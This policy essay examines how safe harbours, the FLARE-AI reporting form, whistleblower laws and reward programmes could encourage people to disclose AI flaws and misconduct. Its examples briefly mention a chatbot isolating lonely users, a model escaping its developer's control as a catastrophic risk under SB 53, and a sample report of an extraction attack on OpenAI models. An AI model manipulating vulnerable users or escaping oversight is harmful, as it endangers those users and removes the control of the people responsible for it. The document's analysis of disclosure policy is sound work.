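AI developers have adopted little of this so far. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, but left the limits unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Piao and colleagues found that by August 2025, 67% of disclosure policies that mentioned AI flaws contained some kind of safe harbour, compared with 18% of policies that did not mention them. The 67% figure probably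 overstates the protection for safety research, since many companies' safe harbours have covered only security.

The bounty company HackerOne (2026) has made the clearest response, introducing a safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it promise that they won't sue good-faith researchers, will exempt them from some terms of service, and will support them if someone else sues over authorised research. HackerOne lists the 2025 paper among the sources of the recommendations it followed. It also advises companies not to decide alone whether someone acted in good faith.

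Adopting the new safe harbour is voluntary, though, and does not change which products a bounty covers, so a finder could have full legal protection and still earn nothing. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic among its customers but does not identify any AI developer that has adopted the safe harbour.

### FLARE-AI and the standard report

The proposed form now exists as FLARE-AI, a free website released as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while one run by MITRE, an American research organisation, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Researchers often did not know where to report a flaw, and companies rarely shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

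FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime even for someone who wants to report it, so FLARE-AI refers those cases to the proper authorities and does not accept the evidence.

Other reports need only six fields, including the AI system, the kind of flaw, a description of the flaw and its impact. Finders can leave out their contact details. They can fill in up to 30 fields if they have more evidence, such as steps to reproduce the problem, results from repeated trials, and session identifiers that help a developer find the conversation in its logs. They can also rate harm to individuals separately from harm to society.

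The paper's sample report describes an attack that extracted part of the internal workings of OpenAI models through the company's public interface. It rates the flaw as high-severity and uncommon, identifies the affected model, explains the method and gives the finder's plan to publish within 30 days. A developer could start checking a report like this without first asking for basic details.

The finder can download the report, which the site does not store, or choose recipients for it, including AI developers, incident databases and public bodies such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. But at launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly.

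The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, between June and August 2025. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. They complained that some terms were confusing, that there was no "unknown" option and that they had nowhere to explain the files they uploaded. The team fixed these problems. Developers wanted more detail than finders wanted to give, so most fields are optional.

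These sessions showed that the form was usable, and they made it easier to use. They did not test whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research. The experts also came mainly from North America and Europe.

FLARE-AI reduces c, the finder's cost of documenting a failure, but it does not pay anyone or verify reports. Its fields for repeated trials would be more useful to whoever judges reports for payment if they were required, at least for claims about how often a failure occurs.

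### Independent judges and contracted evaluators

A separate judge would remove the developer's temptation to reject reports that would cost it money. The nearest example is the DEF CON contest, whose panel Longpre and colleagues call independent. But the panel's members came from the Allen Institute, which made OLMo, and from UL Research Institutes, which worked with the Allen Institute on OLMo's safety. They may well have been fair, and other people at the event helped participants argue their cases. Still, the developer helped to judge its own model, so the contest is better evidence that a panel can judge claims about a model's behaviour than that an independent panel can do so.

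Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs a bounty programme called 0DIN that accepts reports about any company's AI systems and coordinates with the developers. A buyer like Mozilla does not have to protect the reputation of the model it is judging. But it cannot force a developer to hand over logs, preserve an old version or fix the problem. It would therefore find a rare harm to lonely users much harder to confirm than a jailbreak that works every time.

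A public fund could pay for that work, and the US Defense Department's bias contest shows that a government can offer prizes for finding harmful behaviour that is not a security hole. The bill in Congress would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, support voluntary reporting, help to develop measures of severity and set up a national database of AI flaws. Shared measures would help an independent judge, but the bill provides neither rewards nor a safe harbour. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

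Developers can avoid many of the problems of proof by giving outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic said it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Evaluators with such access need not worry about account bans and may be able to examine records that outsiders cannot see.

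Evaluators on a salary or a fixed fee earn the same whether they find a dangerous flaw or nothing. They therefore have no financial reason to exaggerate a failure, and they can spend months establishing that a model is safe in some respect, which no bounty would reward. But they gain nothing directly from searching further once they have finished the agreed work. If the developer chooses them, they may hesitate to offend it for fear of losing access. A few evaluators also cannot try everything that millions of users do, so an outsider may be the first to notice that a chatbot is harming lonely people. Paying evaluators to check the outsider's report would help establish whether it is true, but the outsider would still need a separate reward.

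## What AI insiders stand to lose, and what the law offers them

An employee of an AI company can avoid many of an outsider's problems of proof. Someone with access to the developer's logs might be able to find out in an afternoon how often its chatbot tells lonely users to avoid their families, without risking an account suspension. But employees may also have much more to lose. The relators in the study by Dey and colleagues lost only a few thousand dollars of income a year, while at a leading AI company the loss, L, can run to millions of dollars.

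### Equity, exit contracts and visas

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company was pressing departing employees to sign a contract that forbade them to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The contract would have covered even criticism based on publicly known facts, according to Bullock and Arnold's *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025). Kokotajlo refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms when the press reported them in May 2024, but Kokotajlo could not have known that it would when he refused.

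In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. The signatories asked companies to drop bans on criticism, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish people who went public after other channels had failed, but they did not ask for money.

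The threat to Kokotajlo was so large because AI companies give staff much of their pay as equity. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it ($245,000 to $317,000) in equity. Equity usually vests in stages, so an employee fired one year into a $1.2 million grant that vests evenly over four years would keep $300,000 and lose $900,000.

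At a private company, even vested equity may be hard to sell. Employees often have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company organises and controls, which gives the company another way to pressure them. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 should weaken this pressure on its staff once they are free to sell their shares, but OpenAI is still private. A listing also doesn't reduce the pressure that comes from unvested shares.

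Employees on work visas risk their immigration status as well as money. Most people who lose their job while on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. They may have to move their families abroad and could lose years of progress towards permanent residency.

It can also be hard to show why someone lost their job. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Whoever is right, other employees considering raising a concern can see how uncertain their own case would be.

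### The laws already in force

No general federal law protects private-sector employees in the United States who report wrongdoing. Separate laws cover railways, food companies and other industries, and states have their own laws. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the most important of these for AI companies has been a section of California's labour code that forbids employers from punishing people for reporting a breach of any law or regulation. That section does not protect an employee who reports a dangerous but legal model.

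California partly filled this gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who report a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also happen in one of the ways the law lists, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. SB 53 also protects employees who report violations of the law itself, such as a developer lying about how it manages these risks.

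The safety tester from an earlier section, who found that a new model gave beginners usable instructions for a biological weapon, could probably report this to California's attorney general under SB 53. An employee who discovered that a chatbot was isolating thousands of lonely people probably could not, because the harm happens to one person at a time over many weeks. SB 53's special protection also covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing these risks. LawAI noted at the time that an early draft also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. A salesperson who overheard that the company had faked its safety tests would have to rely on the older law.

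New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower protections. But the state's general labour law already protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it breaks no law. A report about the lonely users' chatbot therefore has a better chance of qualifying in New York than in California.

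The European Union's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, opened an online tool in November 2025 for anonymously reporting breaches of the AI Act. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches. It covers job applicants, volunteers and contractors' staff as well as employees. If a whistleblower suffers harm at work, the employer must prove that it was not retaliation. Authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. An engineer in San Francisco can also use the online tool, but would probably find it hard to enforce European employment rights against an American employer.

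### The bills before Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, 2025) would protect more people than SB 53. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of three problems to the government, Congress or someone with authority inside the company: a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

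An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The employee would have to show that their report contributed to the retaliation. The employer could then win only by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration.

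Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that a tester would have to show both that the model was dangerous and that the company responded badly, and that the company could point to any response, however superficial. They may overstate the problem, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But nobody knows what courts would consider an appropriate response to a model that can help make a weapon, and testers deciding whether to risk their careers would have no earlier cases to guide them.

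A 2016 federal law lets people reveal trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. S. 1792 protects "any lawful act" of reporting and does not change the 2016 law. If an employee gave the government secret test results about a danger that broke no law, the company could therefore argue that the employee had acted unlawfully and lost the bill's protection.

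S. 1792 has made little progress since Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with five colleagues from both parties in May 2025. It was still in committee in June 2026, and only one of the committee's 23 members had co-sponsored it, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The Congressional Record (2026) lists an amendment from the two senators on 24 June, which the Senate ordered "to lie on the table", meaning that it was available for a vote but had not been approved or rejected.

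The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The full Senate had still not passed a version by mid-October, so *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with one from a Senate committee. Negotiators can still add or drop provisions when the two chambers agree on a final text, usually in December.

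The Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft, also has whistleblower protections, but Sayidali and colleagues find it weaker than the other two proposals. All three will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in January.

### Compensation for retaliation and rewards for information

These laws and bills offer money mainly to people whose employers punish them.

| Law or bill | Status | What an employee can get after retaliation |
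|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A court order against the company, and legal fees |
| California's general whistleblower law | In force | Lost pay, and a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| New York's general whistleblower law | In force | Reinstatement, lost pay, a penalty of up to $10,000 and sometimes punitive damages |
| EU whistleblower directive | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Compensation under each country's own law |
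| S. 1792 | In committee in June 2026 | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages |
| Defence bill amendment | Filed in June 2026 | Nearly the same as S. 1792 |

None of these protections pays for the information itself. Under S. 1792, an engineer who proved that a model could help kill thousands of people would receive nothing if the company thanked her, fixed the model and kept her on. An engineer who was fired for reporting a danger he reasonably believed in could claim double back pay, even if the danger turned out not to exist. That is fair, since he lost his job and she did not, but it gives neither of them a financial reason to look for dangers.

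In the first section's formula, protection lowers L but leaves s × F at zero. Even if protection worked perfectly and reduced L to zero, the expected gain from reporting would be −c. An employee who spoke up would keep their career but would still have to pay for a lawyer and spend evenings assembling evidence.

Whether double back pay leaves a fired employee better off can depend on whether the court counts equity as pay. Suppose an engineer earns $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, and wins a case after two years without work. The engineer has lost about $1.1 million. If the court counts only salary, double back pay also comes to about $1.1 million, which just covers the loss, or falls short if the shares have risen in the meantime. If the court counts equity too, the engineer receives about $2.2 million.

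According to Gitau and colleagues, the bill does not mention equity, and courts have treated claims for unvested shares as speculative. They want the law to include equity explicitly. They also point out that a $600,000 payout hardly matters to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. The payout would be 0.01% of that budget.

Ganz and Koch run or advise organisations that help AI whistleblowers. Their July 2026 guide to good legislation makes recommendations in seven areas, including who should be able to report, what remedies they should have and how agencies should handle their reports. It does not recommend awards or explain why it leaves them out. Ganz and Koch are nonetheless open to paying whistleblowers. They helped write the paper by Gitau and colleagues, which suggests letting whistleblowers' equity vest early and compares this incentive to the SEC's awards.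 With Sayidali, they also hold up the SEC as a model because it has rewarded outsiders for years.

A likely explanation is that the guide strongly emphasizes dangers that break no law, so there is no fine from which an award could be paid. It also aims to give lawmakers provisions they can add to existing state or federal laws, whereas awards need an agency to investigate, collect fines and decide who deserves a share.

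The guide does recommend one measure that could make a whistleblower rich, which is to fine companies that retaliate a proportion of their revenue and, ideally, give the money to the person they harmed. Gitau and colleagues suggest a maximum of 1% of worldwide revenue, which would be $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. This would strongly discourage retaliation, but the payment would depend on how badly the company had treated the whistleblower, not on how much the public had gained from the report. An employee who expected to be fired anyway might even make a weak report first in the hope of collecting the fine.

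### What a share of the fines would be worth

Lawmakers could instead pay whistleblowers a share of the fines collected under existing AI laws, as the SEC does with its awards of 10% to 30% of the money collected. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

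The table compares these hypothetical awards with the median pay of an Anthropic engineer, assuming that a euro is worth $1.15.

| Maximum fine | Award of 10% | Award of 30% | Years of median pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation: $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 | 0.2–0.5 |
| RAISE Act, later violation: $3 million | $300,000 | $900,000 | 0.5–1.6 |
| EU, small developer: €15 million | €1.5 million | €4.5 million | 3–9 |
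| EU, developer with turnover of $5 billion: $150 million | $15 million | $45 million | 27–81 |

A share of California's maximum fine would give the engineer between about nine weeks' and six and a half months' pay. That assumes the attorney general wins the largest possible penalty, but SB 53 ties the amount to the severity of the violation. An engineer who expects to spend $30,000 on the claim and lose a year's pay would need $587,000 to break even. If the engineer had a 20% share and an even chance of success, the fine would have to be almost $5.9 million, or six violations at the maximum. Someone with Kokotajlo's $2 million at stake would need a fine of at least $6.7 million, even with a 30% share and certain success.

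The SEC pays awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million. If California copied that threshold, a single violation of SB 53 would not qualify, because the maximum fine for one violation is exactly $1 million. Two or more violations in the same case could pass the threshold together. If a developer published a false safety report and also failed to report a dangerous incident, the penalties could reach $2 million and the award $600,000. To reward someone for exposing a single violation, a state programme would need a lower threshold or larger fines.

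Europe has the opposite problem. Based on Alphabet's 2025 revenue, its maximum fine would be about $12 billion, and a 30% award would be about $3.6 billion. The SEC awarded a little over $2.2 billion to all its whistleblowers between 2012 and mid-2025, according to Bullock and Arnold. No government is likely to pay one person $3.6 billion, and nobody needs that much to risk their career. A $10 million cap, for example, would still allow an award worth about 18 years of the engineer's pay. Most fines will also probably be far below the maximum, because the Commission has to make them proportionate to the breach.

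The EU's fines currently go into public budgets, and a whistleblower whose report led to a fine would receive nothing. The directive allows but does not require member states to offer whistleblowers financial help and psychological support.

### Is protection enough?

The best argument for protection alone is that it can work where there is no fine to share. Bullock and Arnold imagine an AI company whose tests show that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that its employees think are easy to get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results. They argue that it is highly uncertain whether this would be illegal. A law that stops the company from firing an employee who warned the government would be useful either way.

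Protection also requires little and is popular. S. 1792 would bar companies from retaliating against whistleblowers, without requiring them to test their models or get permission to release them. Its sponsors include three Republicans and three Democrats, and 22 groups wrote to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. An award programme, by contrast, would need staff, money and rules about who qualifies. It might also tempt employees to collect confidential files in the hope of a payment, a serious worry in an industry whose secrets are worth billions.

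Some of the evidence cited for protecting whistleblowers is also evidence for paying them. Ganz and Koch write that whistleblowers in other industries bring 40% of fraud to light, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Dyck and colleagues put employees' share at only 17% in their sample of large American companies, so the figure depends heavily on which frauds researchers count. Bullock and Arnold cite the SEC's awards to show how valuable whistleblowers are, but because the SEC was paying those people, we cannot tell from its record how many would have come forward if it had only promised that nobody would fire them.

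Legal protection for whistleblowers has a mixed record. The False Claims Act has entitled employees who suffer retaliation to double back pay since 1986, yet many of the whistleblowers Dey and colleagues studied still reported losing their jobs. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after Enron's collapse, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Gitau and colleagues recount that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under that act, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress closed that loophole in 2010.

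A similar loophole could affect people who test AI models from outside. S. 1792 covers people the employer pays. A researcher at an independent evaluation group may have access to an unreleased model under an unpaid partnership, and the developer can end that access if the researcher reports something embarrassing. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone a developer has given access under a written agreement. That would still leave out academics and members of the public who test a chatbot without one.

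For visa holders, the remedy may also come too late. Someone with 60 days to leave the country would have to wait 180 days before taking a case to court. Gitau and colleagues propose letting these employees stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their complaint is pending, if they can credibly show that retaliation put their visa at risk.

A broad confidentiality agreement can keep other employees from ever filing a complaint, even if no court would enforce it, because they do not know it is unenforceable or cannot afford to find out. Sayidali and colleagues therefore want Congress to ban the agreements themselves, as the SEC's rule does, instead of only making them unenforceable. According to Ganz and Koch, people stay silent mainly because they believe nothing will happen if they report. They recommend deadlines for investigations and technical experts at the agencies that receive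 reports. Awards and protection would not help much if the official who opened the tester's report could not tell whether the model was dangerous.

Dyck and colleagues' comparison of health care with other industries remains the best evidence that money brings more insiders forward, but it cannot fully separate the effect of money from that of legal protection. The False Claims Act also protected health care employees from retaliation, so both the money and the protection may have contributed to the higher rate at which they exposed fraud.

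## Proposals to pay for AI disclosures out of fines

Some proposals go beyond protecting whistleblowers and would pay them out of fines on AI companies, chip suppliers and smugglers. One, which the Senate has passed, would pay for reports of illegal chip exports. Two researchers have outlined an office that would reward people for reporting breaches of AI regulations generally. A more radical plan would require developers to insure against fines and give the whole fine to whoever proved the offence.

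### The Stop Stealing our Chips Act

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces these controls but often does not know where chips end up. *Issue Brief*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says smugglers probably moved hundreds of thousands of advanced chips into China over two years. In the largest case it describes, the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain over 2.9 million pieces of AI chip silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The case was discovered only when an independent firm took a Huawei chip apart and recognised TSMC's work.

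The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would pay people who report illegal exports of American AI chips. Suppose a shipping clerk in Malaysia sees a reseller relabel $100 million worth of American AI servers and send them to China. The clerk does not have to be American to claim an award, but must provide original information under penalty of perjury. The clerk can report through a website or anonymously, for instance through a lawyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then has 60 days to decide whether the report is credible and, if it is, to open a formal investigation. BIS must update the clerk at least every 90 days under the text that passed, although *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), the announcement by Sen. Mark Warner's office, says every 30 days.

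If BIS fines the reseller, the award is 10% to 30% of what it collects, depending on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. The maximum administrative fine in January 2025 was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. On $100 million of servers, the fine could reach $200 million and the award $20 million to $60 million. The earlier version that IAPS describes paid only when penalties exceeded $1 million. The Senate dropped that threshold, so even a fine of $374,474 could bring an award of about $37,000 to $112,000.

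The clerk may well get much less. If BIS can seize only $2 million from the reseller, the award falls to between $200,000 and $600,000, and if it can seize nothing, the award is zero. IAPS acknowledges that many smugglers are small companies in places like Singapore and Malaysia with no American presence, but argues that the big server makers and distributors are mostly American, and that many foreign companies have American assets or depend on American banks. Also, under the bill the government "may" pay an award, whereas the SEC must pay a whistleblower who qualifies.

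The fines would go into a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund. According to the bill's text on congress.wiki (2026), the fund would receive fines only from cases that began with or depended on a whistleblower's information. It would pay for awards, for the staff who review reports and, once BIS had paid all outstanding awards, for general enforcement. Anything left at the end of the year, apart from money set aside for awards, would go to the Treasury. IAPS objects to letting BIS spend the money on general enforcement, because the agency could then raise its budget by pursuing unjust penalties.

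Awards may be modest in most years. IAPS reports that annual export penalties since 2011 have ranged from $2.4 million to more than $1 billion, with a median of $29 million. If tips had led to every penalty in the median year, awards would have totalled $2.9 million to $8.7 million. A single large case could bring much larger awards. IAPS says TSMC might face a $1 billion fine, from which the people who discovered the violation could have received up to $300 million under such a law.

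A Treasury programme already rewards reports of money laundering and sanctions violations, and BIS has encouraged people to report smuggling to it. But the programme pays only if the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action, so a fine from BIS alone does not qualify. The new bill would allow rewards when BIS alone issues a fine. It would also entitle employees who suffered retaliation to double back pay and let them go straight to federal court.

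The bill has strong support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed the bill on 20 May without objection. Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* shows that the House received it the next day and held it at the desk, where a bill waits until the House takes it up or sends it to a committee. It was still there in June. In July, lawmakers expected to add three other chip bills, but not this one, to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026) from Sen. Banks's office. Like the bills in the previous section, it will lapse if it does not pass by January.

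Even if it becomes law, the bill will not pay anyone for finding a faulty or dangerous model, because the offence is sending a chip to a forbidden buyer. The programme could cover models if BIS restricted their export. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced models, but the Commerce Department said in May that it would withdraw the rule. Under such a rule, an insider could earn an award by reporting an illegal transfer of weights, but not by reporting harm to the model's users.

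### An office for AI whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, propose a broader programme in which a single office would receive and investigate tips about breaches of AI regulations across the industry, and pay people whose information led to a sanction. The office could enforce domestic rules, export controls or even an international agreement to limit AI development. A country might be less tempted to break such an agreement if its own engineers could earn money by reporting the breach.

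Suppose a law requires developers to test new models for the ability to help build biological weapons, and an engineer discovers that her employer faked the tests. She knows about the office from her mandatory training, and trusts it because officials and industry leaders have endorsed it. She first asks the office's advice service whether her evidence gives her reasonable cause to suspect a breach. She then reports anonymously, and the office's cybersecurity measures protect her name.

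The office has enough staff to investigate properly. The company is forbidden to punish her if it identifies her, and she can enter witness protection if anyone threatens her with violence. Finally, the regulator imposes a sanction larger than the company's expected gain from faking the tests, and she receives a large percentage of it. These steps cover all ten of Beri and Baker's recommendations. Beri and Baker also suggest giving foreign whistleblowers S visas, which the United States grants to informants.

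They would start with the SEC's award range of 10% to 30%, but go higher if fines were not large enough. The size of the fine also affects deterrence. If a company would gain $100 million by faking the tests and has a 20% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $500 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. California's SB 53 caps the fine for a single violation at $1 million, which, at the same chance of detection, would deter only companies that stood to gain less than $200,000.

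The proposal is based on a study of 30 whistleblowers whose cases date from 1978 to 2020. Beri and Baker chose them at random from two public lists of well-known whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit, and one from Wikipedia. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews and news reports to record 58 details, such as how the person discovered the wrongdoing and why they reported it.

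| What they looked for | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation that did wrong | at least 90% |
| Had a moral motive | at least 87% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43–57% |
| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The ranges reflect missing information. For example, seventeen people clearly suffered retaliation, and three others may have. Four received death threats, which explains the recommendation about witness protection. Motives could also overlap, and at least a third of the whistleblowers seemed to hold a grudge.

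Only four of the 30 reported through a formal process that could have paid them, so the figures on motives don't show that money is unnecessary. People who come forward without a reward tend to have other reasons. The sample is therefore good evidence of who reports for free, but very weak evidence of how many others would report for money. Beri and Baker recognise this, and base their case for rewards mainly on economic theory, laboratory experiments and the SEC's record.

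The sample is also too small for precise estimates. Moral motives appeared in 26 of 30 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 96%, and financial motives appeared in eight, which gives 12% to 46%. These intervals account for chance but not for bias from the lists, which favour famous and mostly American cases, or from judging people's motives partly by what they told reporters. Beri and Baker tried to limit the second bias by comparing several accounts of each case, including what colleagues who kept quiet had stood to gain or lose.

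A more serious limitation is that every whistleblower in the sample eventually succeeded. Because the sample consists of famous whistleblowers, it leaves out employees who stayed silent out of fear and those whose reports went nowhere. The study therefore cannot measure how many more people would have come forward with better protection, although it shows that retaliation is common even among those who succeeded. As Beri and Baker say, the low rate of anonymity is particularly unreliable because anonymous people seldom become famous.

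### Fine-insured bounties

Both proposals so far depend on an agency that has the staff and the will to investigate. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has instead suggested letting anyone investigate an offence and prove it in court. Everyone would need insurance that covered their fines, and the insurer would pay the fine as a bounty to the person who proved the offence. A 2025 proposal on the online forum LessWrong applies these "fine-insured bounties" to AI.

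Suppose a law requires developers to have an approved laboratory test each new model for dangerous biological knowledge before release, and fines them $50 million for skipping the test. An investigator suspects that a start-up skipped it and spends $500,000 gathering evidence. If a court finds the start-up guilty, its insurer pays the investigator $50 million. The investigation is worth its cost if the chance of success is above 1%. An agency might instead pay 20% of the fine, in which case the chance would have to be above 5%.

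The insurer then has its own reason to prevent breaches by the start-up. If it thinks there is a 2% chance each year that somebody will prove a breach, it expects to pay $1 million a year and has to charge at least that much for the policy. If inspections could cut the chance to 0.5%, they would reduce the insurer's expected payments by $750,000 a year, so it could afford to put an inspector in the start-up's offices. It could also refuse to cover a developer that would not let an inspector in. Under Hanson's plan, the contract between insurer and start-up would set out how the insurer monitored the start-up and how it could punish the start-up after paying a fine.

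This insurance would fund a reward even when the offender cannot pay a fine, which the award programmes could not do. Presto Automation, whose drive-through software relied on human workers, paid the SEC no fine, partly because it was in poor financial condition. If it had carried such insurance, whoever proved the offence could have collected from the insurer.

The plan works much less well when the offence is vague. Suppose the law instead imposes the $50 million fine on any developer that fails to take reasonable care of vulnerable users. One insurer might estimate a 1% chance that a court will find a careful developer guilty, and another might estimate 20%. The first would then expect the policy to cost it $500,000 a year, and the second $10 million. A cautious insurer might refuse to cover the developer, or insist that its chatbot stop talking to lonely people, including those it helps.

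Vagueness would also attract weak claims. If filing a claim costs $100,000, it is worth filing at any chance of success above 0.2%. Because the prize is so large, filing would still be worthwhile at any chance above 0.8% even if an unsuccessful finder had to pay the insurer $300,000 for its legal costs.

Lawmakers could avoid this by defining the offence precisely. It is easy to establish from documents whether an approved laboratory tested a model before release. But a developer could run every required test and still release a chatbot that isolates its users in a way none of the tests measured. A limit on how often a chatbot may behave in a certain way would cover more, though proving a breach could take thousands of conversations. The bounty could pay for that work, but only after lawmakers had written the limit into law.

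### False reports and the size of the reward

A reward gives people a reason to make things up as well as to tell the truth. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false reports matters less than their chance of succeeding. Their argument follows Givati's model, where the risk of a false accusation weakens the incentive to obey the law. A company obeys only if:

(q₁ − q₀) × F > G

Here q₁ is the chance of a fine if the company breaks the law, q₀ is the chance if it obeys, F is the fine and G is what the company would gain by breaking the law. Suppose G is $6 million, F is $20 million, q₁ is 40% and q₀ is 5%. Breaking the law raises the company's expected fines by $7 million, which is more than it would gain, so it obeys. If a larger reward brings more true reports but also many more false ones, q₁ might rise to 50% and q₀ to 25%. Breaking the law would then raise expected fines by only $5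 million, so the company would break it, even though the larger reward makes violations more likely to be exposed.

Beri and Baker are right that good checking could prevent this, but the number of false reports still matters. If each false report has a 1% chance of fooling an official, five about an honest company give it a 5% chance of a fine, and 100 give it a 63% chance, assuming each is judged separately. More reports also make good checking harder. Beri and Baker cite a complaint that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort tens of thousands of tips a year. With 40 people and 25,000 tips, each person would have to handle two or three tips every working day.

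The Stop Stealing our Chips Act discourages false or baseless reports. Lying on a report made under penalty of perjury is a crime, and BIS can ban anyone who has sent it several reports that were not credible. An anonymous sender could evade the ban for a time, but BIS can demand a name before it pays. Private bounty hunters would need other restraints, such as a deposit they forfeit if a court finds their claim baseless.

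Beri and Baker also use Givati's theory to argue for unusually large rewards for AI whistleblowers. In his model, the best reward rises with both the company's gain from breaking the law and the whistleblower's loss from reporting it. Beri and Baker expect both to be high. AI companies could gain a great deal from any advantage over their rivals, and employees who report them may give up extraordinary pay. OpenAI's chief executive said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

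But in the same model, the best reward falls to zero once the whistleblower's loss is large enough, and an employee with millions of dollars in unvested shares could be close to that point. Protecting those shares would reduce the loss, so a moderate reward might be enough. The model therefore gives clearer support for combining rewards with protection than for raising the reward percentage.

### Collusion, staged offences and hush money

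A reward larger than the fine would encourage fraud. Suppose a state fined a developer $1 million for a violation but paid the employee who reported it $2 million, to make up for lost shares. The developer and employee could stage a violation, pay the fine, collect the reward and split the extra $1 million. Beri and Baker therefore want the reward to stay below the fine. This limit would keep rewards small under a law with small fines, however much the employee stands to lose.

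IAPS similarly considers it highly unlikely that people would stage smuggling in order to report it, because BIS would pay rewards only out of the wrongdoer's penalty. This argument is convincing when the smuggler and the informant share their money, since together they would lose at least 70% of any fine, but less so when the informant tricks somebody else. For example, a broker could steer a careless reseller towards a forbidden buyer, then report the sale and keep the award while the reseller paid the fine.

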